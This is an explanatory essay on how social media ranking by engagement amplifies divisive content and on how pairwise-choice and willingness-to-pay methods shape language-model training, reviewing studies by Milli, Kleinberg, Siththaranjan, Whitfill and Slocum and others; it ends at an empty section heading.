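Facebook's staff had to guess what users wanted from their emojis and comments. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users directly which tweets they wanted to see, and compared those with the tweets the platform's algorithm picked. They did the study a few months before Twitter became X.

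Twitter ranked tweets by predicted *engagement*, which covers whatever users do with content, such as clicking, replying, sharing or lingering. A company that treats engagement as a sign of what people want relies on *revealed preferences*, those suggested by behaviour. *Stated preferences* are what people say they want when asked. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, since people may give answers that make them look good or that don't match what they later do. Critics of social media worry that behaviour can also mislead, because people often click before they have had time to think.

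Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but they couldn't separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' own choices. A feed may be full of angry posts because the user follows angry people. Research on YouTube had the same problem. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had blamed YouTube's recommendations.

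### Ten chosen tweets and ten new ones

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This second set served as a baseline because the algorithm's ranking that day did not affect it.

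Participants then read the tweets from both sets in random order. For each, they said how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how far left or right it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other political side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

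The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
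| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet from the algorithm angrier than 68% of the newest tweets, and a difference of 0.75 would make it angrier than 77%. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more sadness and anxiety. They left readers feeling slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a company wants its users to enjoy themselves and return.

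These figures measure how strong a feeling readers thought each tweet expressed. Brady and colleagues found that readers tend to overestimate how outraged a tweet's author is. But the same readers judged both sets of tweets, so a general tendency to exaggerate wouldn't by itself produce a difference between them. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets' content, and the results were broadly similar.

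### Do users dislike what they engage with?

The audit supports critics' frequent claim that engagement-based ranking gives people things they don't want, but only for political tweets. Across all tweets, the algorithm did slightly better than a feed that shows the newest tweets, when it should have done worse if people usually disliked what they engaged with. It most likely did better because it chose well among sports, jokes, hobbies and other nonpolitical tweets.

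But the gain was very small. Suppose "no" scores −1, "indifferent" 0 and "yes" 1, and the answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations would then mean about one tweet in twenty moving up a step, such as from "indifferent" to "yes". The drop of 0.18 for political tweets would mean about one in seven moving down a step. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first. Anyone who used this extra time to measure how much people valued the feed would have missed that they wanted the political tweets less.

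Newest-first is also a demanding baseline in one respect, because it draws only on accounts the user has chosen to follow. An algorithm that draws on the whole site has to be fairly good at selecting tweets to match it. Engagement seems to have been a slightly useful signal of what people wanted on most subjects, but a misleading one on politics.

Wanting to see a tweet is also different from judging its subject important. Someone may consider a war the most important news of the year and still not want to read about it on Twitter before bed. People answered the question about some twenty tweets in one sitting, so their answers don't necessarily show *reflective endorsement*, meaning approval they would still give after time, information and thought.

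### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues used the answers to simulate a different feed. They took each person's tweets from both sets, about twenty in total, and kept the ten the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

Most of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side, but the simulated feed had about as many attacks on their opponents as Twitter's. For example, a Democrat might want more tweets in which Democrats mock Republicans and none in which Republicans mock Democrats. If her feed had one of each, ranking by her answers would halve the mockery but leave only the tweet she agrees with. The simulated feed did not significantly change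 how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's own.

People sometimes still prefer their own side after they stop to think. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. People may be more willing to stand by their political loyalties than by a preference for their own race or religion.

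A small change to the simulation avoided most of the problem. When several tweets had the same score, the researchers chose the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. But it also meant that the researchers, not the users, had decided that hostility was bad.

People may give different answers if they think about a whole feed instead of single posts. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In an earlier survey, they had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They blamed the ranking algorithms for this gap. The researchers then asked them to build a news feed for an invented person. Participants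 prioritised accuracy and diverse views, but left room for posts the person would find entertaining or relevant. They considered these feeds better and more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement.

The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues left out four people who didn't have one. They asked participants to choose for someone else so that they would be less tempted to give respectable answers about themselves, but this may also have made them more high-minded. Still, the interviews help explain the simulated feed. A person can sincerely value diverse views and still say no to almost every actual post from the other side. A company that wanted to follow stated preferences would have to decide whether to ask users about specific posts or about their general principles.

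### The limits of the audit and X's newer ranking

The audit captured Twitter's feed over a little more than two weeks in 2023. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a large national survey from 2020, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. Participants had to read every tweet, while ordinary users scroll past many. The simulated feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so those twenty may have included few civil posts from the other side that people would have accepted.

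The algorithm also had some influence on the newest-first feed. Users often follow accounts Twitter has recommended, and people who tweet may have learned to write the kind of tweets the algorithm promotes. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the audit may understate how much the algorithm changed what people saw.

Twitter published part of its ranking code a few weeks after the audit. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes an analysis in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 75 if the tweet's author answered it. As in Facebook's formula, writing something counted for far more than tapping a button, whether the writer was grateful or furious.

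In January 2026, X moved to a ranking model that borrows its design from the language model Grok-1. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the model still ranks posts by how likely users are to engage with them, but it learns to predict this without hand-written features. X published its working weights in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it.

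X's formula also takes account of what users say they don't want. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the 2023 formula already gave such feedback a high weight. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the code through late 2026 and found that a like added 0.708 points, while tapping "not interested" subtracted 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. X multiplies these weights by its predictions, so a 1% chance that someone will tap "not interested" cancels out a 79% chance of a like. Tapping the button is like volunteering a stated preference, but most people rarely do it, so X has much less data for predicting it than for predicting likes.

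X has also had to respond to people who write for the algorithm. In November 2026, it added labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. A post labeled as pushing for replies is supposed to earn no points for the replies it gets, though Mick couldn't confirm from the public code that X had switched this rule on.

These changes could mean that X's feed now contains more or less anger than the one Milli and colleagues studied, and reading the code isn't enough to tell which. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considered the code less transparent than it first appears, because a trained model now selects the posts.

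### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could produce this gap even if it had the best intentions and cared more about its users than about advertising. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been the right thing to do.

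Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post it wants to see, and after each post it wants another with probability q. Viewing a post also means giving up whatever else the user could have been doing, which is worth W. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and with probability p it moves on to the next one, even if the reflective self has had enough. The researchers call p the content's *moreishness*.

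On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) that bring no benefit. The expected session length T and the net benefit S to the reflective self are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if S would be negative.

As an example, let W be 1. A company starts with the feed in the top row and tries three changes.

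| Feed | Posts wanted | Unwanted extra posts | Value of each wanted post | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More good posts | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish posts | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Padded posts | 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 |

All three changes lengthen the average session from five posts to eight, so a company that measured only session length would consider them equally successful. But only the first makes the user better off. Moreish posts keep people scrolling after they have had enough. Padded posts make them take longer to get what they came for, as when one short instructional clip is stretched into a series of videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content in their model isn't the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish than the most beneficial content or hold people's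 interest longer while giving them less value per post.

The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit without warning. If the company keeps making the posts in the third row increasingly moreish, sessions get longer until the unwanted extras reach five and the net benefit falls to zero. With any more extras, the user would do better to delete the app, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to nothing.

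An exciting video can appeal to both selves, and a moderate amount of moreishness can benefit the user if posts become more valuable as they become more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to find out when to trust engagement, for example by comparing how long people say they had wanted to stay with how long they did stay.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who spends an evening laughing at silly videos and feels guilty the next day might disagree. The audit is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it. Twitter's algorithm increased the time people spent and showed them political tweets they wanted less, but moreish posts and lower-value posts could explain this equally well. Milli and colleagues didn't ask whether people had stayed longer than they meant to.

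### Posts that both sides value

Ranking the simulated feed by users' own answers removed anger partly by removing their opponents' posts. *Bridging-based ranking* tries to avoid this by favouring posts that people on both sides of a divide would value. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, while 45% of each party like another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has more support overall, by 50% to 45%. A simple bridging rule could rank each post by its support in the party that likes it less, and the second post would then win by 45% to 10%. Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that X's Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, already use a form of bridging.

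Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 American presidential election. For six months, a browser extension changed what people saw when they used these sites on a computer. The study compared 9,386 people, some of whom kept the normal feeds while the others had one of these rankings:

- Posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning moved up.
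- The same posts moved up, while insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity moved down.
- Posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans replaced some political posts.
- Posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value replaced other political posts.
- News from 95 credible and politically varied sources appeared among the usual posts.

The researchers measured *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On average, the new rankings reduced the polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points, as participants felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. That is a small change, though Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year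 in recent decades.

Two of the rankings each reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and demoting hostile posts while promoting constructive ones reduced it by 0.042. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, and neither did choosing posts that both parties would value, which is the ranking closest to the rule in the example above. However, the study was too small to show that some rankings worked better than others.

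The average effect was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Other experiments make the effect more believable. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to move hostile political posts down X's feed. After ten days, the gap in warmth had changed by 2.1 points. But earlier experiments that gave Facebook and Instagram users newest-first feeds found no effect on polarization.

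With the new rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, says nobody knows why. Stafford guesses that X had become so infuriating that people found the new rankings a relief. At least on X, then, maximising outrage may not maximise time on the site.

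People's reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from adding news and from challenging stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and political news can be depressing. The ranking that moved hostile posts down did not significantly worsen people's experience. Moving hostile posts down may annoy users less than adding posts that researchers think would do them good.

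The team expects larger effects if a company adopted such a ranking, because it would also reach people's phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. The second point is plausible given how European parties adapted to Facebook's ranking, but the experiment couldn't test it because people were still writing posts for the old algorithms.

### Less weight for extreme users

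Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders design feeds. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned them to 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users.

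Compared with newest-first, the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political posts the most. After the election, it showed nearly 80% more outrage and about 57% more political posts. This agrees with the audit of Twitter, but here the researchers knew exactly how the feed worked. The third feed showed less outrage and fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

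A few very active people can dominate a feed that counts reactions. If five people in a hundred each react to 40 posts and the other 95 react to one each, the five supply 200 of the 295 reactions. Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that hardly anyone in the study had engaged with toxic or highly emotional posts, and that small groups dominated both the writing of extreme content and the reactions to it. The engagement feed had used these groups' enthusiasm as a measure of what the whole network wanted.

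Brady described the third feed as making users' voices more equal without judging content. But according to Northwestern's account, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from giving extreme users less weight.

The engagement feed also led people to think that others in their network disliked the opposing party more. Yet it made them underestimate how tolerant their network was of toxic posts, perhaps because they saw so many people arguing with the people who wrote them. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. In Brady's earlier experiments, people learned to post outrage when it earned them likes, but eight weeks of reading an angrier feed apparently didn't have the same effect.

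How much people enjoy a feed may also be a poor guide to how well it informs them. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people reacted to short arguments about political and social topics. About 1,000 others reported their beliefs before and after reading feeds that different algorithms had compiled from these arguments. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (University of Copenhagen) reports that ranking by engagement showed people arguments that appealed to them but could mislead them.

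Giving extreme users less weight also has a drawback that average enjoyment doesn't measure. An algorithm that counts only how often people post would treat someone who posts fifty times a day because her town's drinking water is unsafe much like someone who posts fifty insults a day. Filtering out toxic language would help to tell them apart, unless she also posted insults out of anger.

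## Pairwise comparisons and willingness to pay in language-model training

When developers train language models on people's choices between answers, each choice counts the same however much the rater cares. Social media feeds have the opposite problem, because the ranking counts every extra reaction and a few enthusiastic users can dominate. Language-model developers still want scores that show how much better one answer is than another, and most get them from the Bradley–Terry model.

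### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference from how consistently people choose. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, raters pick each half the time. They pick A 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher, 88% if it is 2 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. Developers use the formula in reverse, so if raters pick A 73% of the time, developers give A a score 1 higher than B's. Choices can reveal only these gaps, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any of the predictions.

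The method makes sense if people hesitate over small differences and agree about large ones, but people can be just as certain about small differences. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two pairs of answers. The first pair differs only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other is dangerously wrong. Nearly everyone would pick the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

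Even if raters behave exactly as the formula assumes, near-certain choices contain little information about the stakes. Raters pick the worse answer about once in 21 comparisons when the gap is 3, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10. To tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 15, a developer would need tens of thousands of judgments of the same two answers. Real datasets typically contain one judgment per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the gap mostly from how raters judged similar answers.

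### When raters disagree

A single set of scores also has to represent people who want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 3 units and 40% prefer answer B by 10, on a scale that means the same for everyone. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units. But raters in the larger group pick A about 95% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so A's share of the pooled choices is

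$$0.6 \times 0.9526 + 0.4 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.57$$

A wins by about 57% to 43%, and its score is about 0.29 higher than B's. If the smaller group preferred B by 100 units instead of 10, A's share would still be 57%. It would also be 57% if every rater preferred A by 0.29 units. The split is the same in all three cases, although B is far better on average in the first two and slightly worse in the third.

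The next stage of training can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the answer's score and β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If the model originally gave A and B equally often and β is 10, it will give A about 95% of the time after training. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training, which makes a 57% majority look the same as unanimity.

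### Why pooled choices amount to a Borda count

With more than two answers, the Bradley–Terry model turns out to follow an old voting rule. The *Borda count* of an answer is the average probability that people prefer it to the other candidates:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate answers, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is their number, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$. The points system for clubs that Arrow criticised is the same rule in another form. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts, provided it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. Training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all its opponents, matches its average win rate in the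 data, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score.

A person's contribution to an answer's Borda count is the share of the other answers they consider worse. This can't exceed 100% however badly they want the answer, so the rule gives less weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 20% of users gain 10 units each from this information and the other 80% lose 1, the average gain is 1.2 units. But most choices favor answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

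The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people disagree to the same extent about every answer. The two rankings differ on answers that a few people need badly and most people don't. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

The Borda count also depends on which answers are on the list. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and the rest prefer B. The language model then produces a third answer, a paraphrase of B that every rater ranks just below B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against its paraphrase, for an average of 70%, so adding the paraphrase moves the minority's choice into first place. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a particular risk for language models, which can express the same answer in many ways.

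The majority could win again by lying. If they all claimed to prefer the paraphrase to B, B's average would fall to 40%, the paraphrase would reach 50% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Raters paid by the hour may not bother, but users who depend on a chatbot have more reason to.

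Raters can also disagree because developers ask them different questions. In one dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. One version of this method reduced the 25% to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. A wide range indicates that people disagree about an answer, but the model learned the range from the same choices, so its width can't show how much the objectors have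 at stake.

### How much average utility the choices can cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank answers by average utility if it sees only anonymous choices. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility can be lost. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 would always achieve the highest possible average utility.

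In their setting, each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number β (separate from the one above) sets how sharply users distinguish between answers. When β is 10, a difference of 0.1 leads to the better answer 73% of the time. If each user makes one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

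$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 5 when β is 10. The proof uses a population with a small, intense minority. As an example, let 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other. Yet every answer wins half its comparisons against every other, so the data give no clue which one is special, and with many candidates a guess will rarely find it. The minority's difference in value is 100 times the majority's, but it moves their choices only 20 times as far from an even split.

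For large β, ordinary training on human feedback has a distortion of at least about β, twice this minimum. If there is no limit on how far the language model can drift from its starting point, the distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 25 when β is 10. Limiting the drift, as developers do in practice, can make the distortion grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the most common comparisons best. If most of these involve an answer C that the language model can hardly ever give, the scores of A and B will mainly reflect how each did against C. The choice is then between A and B, and training may favor the one with much lower average utility.

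Gölz and colleagues found that a different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the lowest possible distortion even when drift is limited. Without using scores, it looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other model within the permitted drift. This protects against the worst outcomes but doesn't recover the missing information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, where A won 57% of the choices, Nash learning would also choose A.

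These results describe worst-case populations, so they don't show how much utility any actual chatbot loses. But Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, ranks the models with the same formula, so its top model could be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. A model that is useful on average can also serve one group badly, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best possible guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups at once.

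### An impossibility theorem for a single person

Whitfill and Slocum show that ordinal choices can mislead a developer even if nobody disagrees. In their example, two language models answer three prompts. On one prompt, the first model avoids a critical medical error, which is worth 100 units. On each of the other two, the second model gives a slightly better answer, worth 0.2 units. Counting wins would favor the second model by two to one, though the first is better by 100 units to 0.4.

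Their theorem generalises this. If the data record only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, no algorithm can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models to choose from. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to the second.
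2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answers are better. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, and the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2.
3. Both developers would label every pair of answers in the same way, so the algorithm would receive identical data from them.
4. It would therefore select the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong one.

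More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two developers would keep giving the same labels. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) examines the related question of how close to the best model anyone could get with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

Training involves trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples through a run of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The model improved overall but ended up doing worse on 27% of the examples than it had at the start. The data contained no information about which examples it would matter least to get worse at.

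A defender of the Bradley–Terry model could object that the proof assumes perfectly consistent labels. If the two developers made mistakes as the formula describes, each would choose more consistently on the prompt they cared about, and enough repeated comparisons would reveal the difference. Whitfill and Slocum answer that datasets rarely repeat a comparison, and that consistency is a poor guide to importance, as the spelling mistake shows. The theorem also doesn't rule out other ordinal questions, such as asking the developers which whole model they prefer. That would settle the matter, but Whitfill and Slocum think a person might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

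### Asking raters what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters for their *willingness to pay*, the largest sum a person says they would give for an improvement. Five people, some undergraduates and others freelancers with experience of rating language models, judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset. Raters put the better answer on top and entered the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. They reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. For some of the data, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, which gave them a fixed point of the kind jurors lack when they set damages.

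One high value, 6.34, was for a full explanation of data structures over an answer containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than an adequate one.

The researchers then changed what the reward model tries to do. Instead of predicting which answer a rater will choose, it tries to make the gap between the two scores equal to the payment. If $w_i$ is the payment for moving from answer $y_i$ to answer $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$, training minimises

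$$\sum_i \big( r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i \big)^2$$

Suppose the reward model starts by giving all answers the same score. Under the usual objective, each comparison pushes the two scores apart equally hard. Under the new one, the push is proportional to the payment, so the comparison about data structures counts about 49 times as much as the one about nuclear families. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the most preferred model if the data cover every possible comparison and each payment equals the true difference in value. They also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent.

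A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, so the payments weren't just noise. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments count against the Bradley–Terry model, because they cluster more tightly than its formula implies. This evidence is weaker, because the formula describes how consistently people choose between two given answers and doesn't specify how the value of improvements should vary from one prompt to the next.

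### Three experiments

All three experiments compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses payments or other exact differences. In the first, two language models differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to say which model they preferred overall. Each method used the raters' judgments of the three prompts to decide which model to favour. Payments led to the preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, and choices did so in 83%. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, where payments succeeded 92% of the time and choices 33%. (The two figures add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct if the rater had no preference.)

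This is the most direct evidence that payments help with trade-offs, because the raters judged the models as a whole. But raters who have just put a price on each improvement may rely on those prices when comparing the models. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which could make the effect look larger than it is.

The second experiment simulated the raters. A reward model scored pairs of answers from a large public collection, and the researchers used the scores to train two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open language model. One copy learned from the exact gap between the scores, and the other only from which score was higher. The first scored 50% higher on average, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps. However, the same reward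 model supplied the labels and graded the results, and Whitfill and Slocum had already adjusted it on their own payment data. The experiment shows how useful perfect cardinal data would be, but human raters make errors when they report gaps, and it didn't test how close real payments come to perfect data.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained the same small model on the real payments. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference between two answers was and whether it concerned substance or style.

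| | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

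Training with willingness-to-pay data didn't make the model noticeably better at favouring the preferred answer, and the versions trained with and without it both did little better than chance. But the version trained with it did better on substance and worse on style, as Whitfill and Slocum had hoped.

The four-point gain in the second row is partly circular, because the researchers weighted the test by the same kind of label they had used in training. Claude's judgments and Arena-Hard are more independent tests, and the version trained on payments did better on both. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was more than 50% higher, but that is about two extra wins in 100, and both versions lost to GPT-4 at least 94% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for this result.

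The size of the advantage also depended on how tightly training held the model to its starting point. On the payment-weighted test, the advantage was 4 points at the main setting, 28 at a looser one and 5 at a tighter one. At the tighter setting, both versions favoured the preferred answer 34% of the time on the unweighted test, well below chance. Training with payments did better on the weighted tests at every setting, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

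### What the payments measure

The raters didn't actually pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing research that found little difference between hypothetical and real payments. The median overstatement in the review of 28 studies mentioned earlier was 35%, but this would do no harm if it applied equally to every answer, because only relative payments matter here. The bird survey points to a more serious problem, since people's offers barely changed when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. A rater might offer $5 to correct a wrong drug dose whether ten patients or ten thousand will read the answer.

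The rater also has to guess what a better answer would be worth to the patient who asked the question. Someone who pays for their own medical advice reveals a preference, but a rater's payment may be closer to a quick estimate of importance than to preference strength as defined here. That could be an advantage for a developer who wants to know which errors to fix first. But raters might do just as well if the developer asked them how important each difference is, which Whitfill and Slocum didn't test.

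Some raters may not have a settled view. In a separate check, Whitfill and Slocum's raters agreed with each other only about 67% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up answers on the spot when they have no real opinion, especially about values. Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Asking for a sum of money doesn't solve this problem, because a person with no opinion can still type a number.

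Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation so that raters who name large sums don't dominate. This is harmless with one rater, since doubling all their payments wouldn't change which model they prefer. With several raters, it gives everyone's payments the same spread, which can erase real differences if the raters judge different kinds of prompts. Suppose one rater sees medical questions, where payments have a standard deviation of $20, and another sees requests for poems, where it is $1. After rescaling, a $20 correction to a drug dose counts the same as a $1 improvement to a rhyme. Each training example had only one rater, so the method relies on raters getting a similar mix of prompts.

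The theorem doesn't cover disagreement between people either. Whitfill and Slocum say they aim to satisfy the developer's preference, not to combine the preferences of a population. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's judgment, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. Whitfill and Slocum's raters have the first role, so differences in how freely they name large sums are measurement error to remove. If raters represented the public, the same differences might reflect how much each person has at stake, and removing them would be a political decision.

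Payments could in principle handle disagreement as well. Training on squared error makes the reward model learn the average payment. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 10, the model would correctly favour B by 2.2 if everyone reported honestly and a dollar meant the same to each rater. But raters would have the same reason to exaggerate as the residents in the town vote. If just one of 100 raters wrote 300 instead of 3 in support of A, A would win. Rescaling each rater's payments limits this exaggeration.

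### Other ways to record strength

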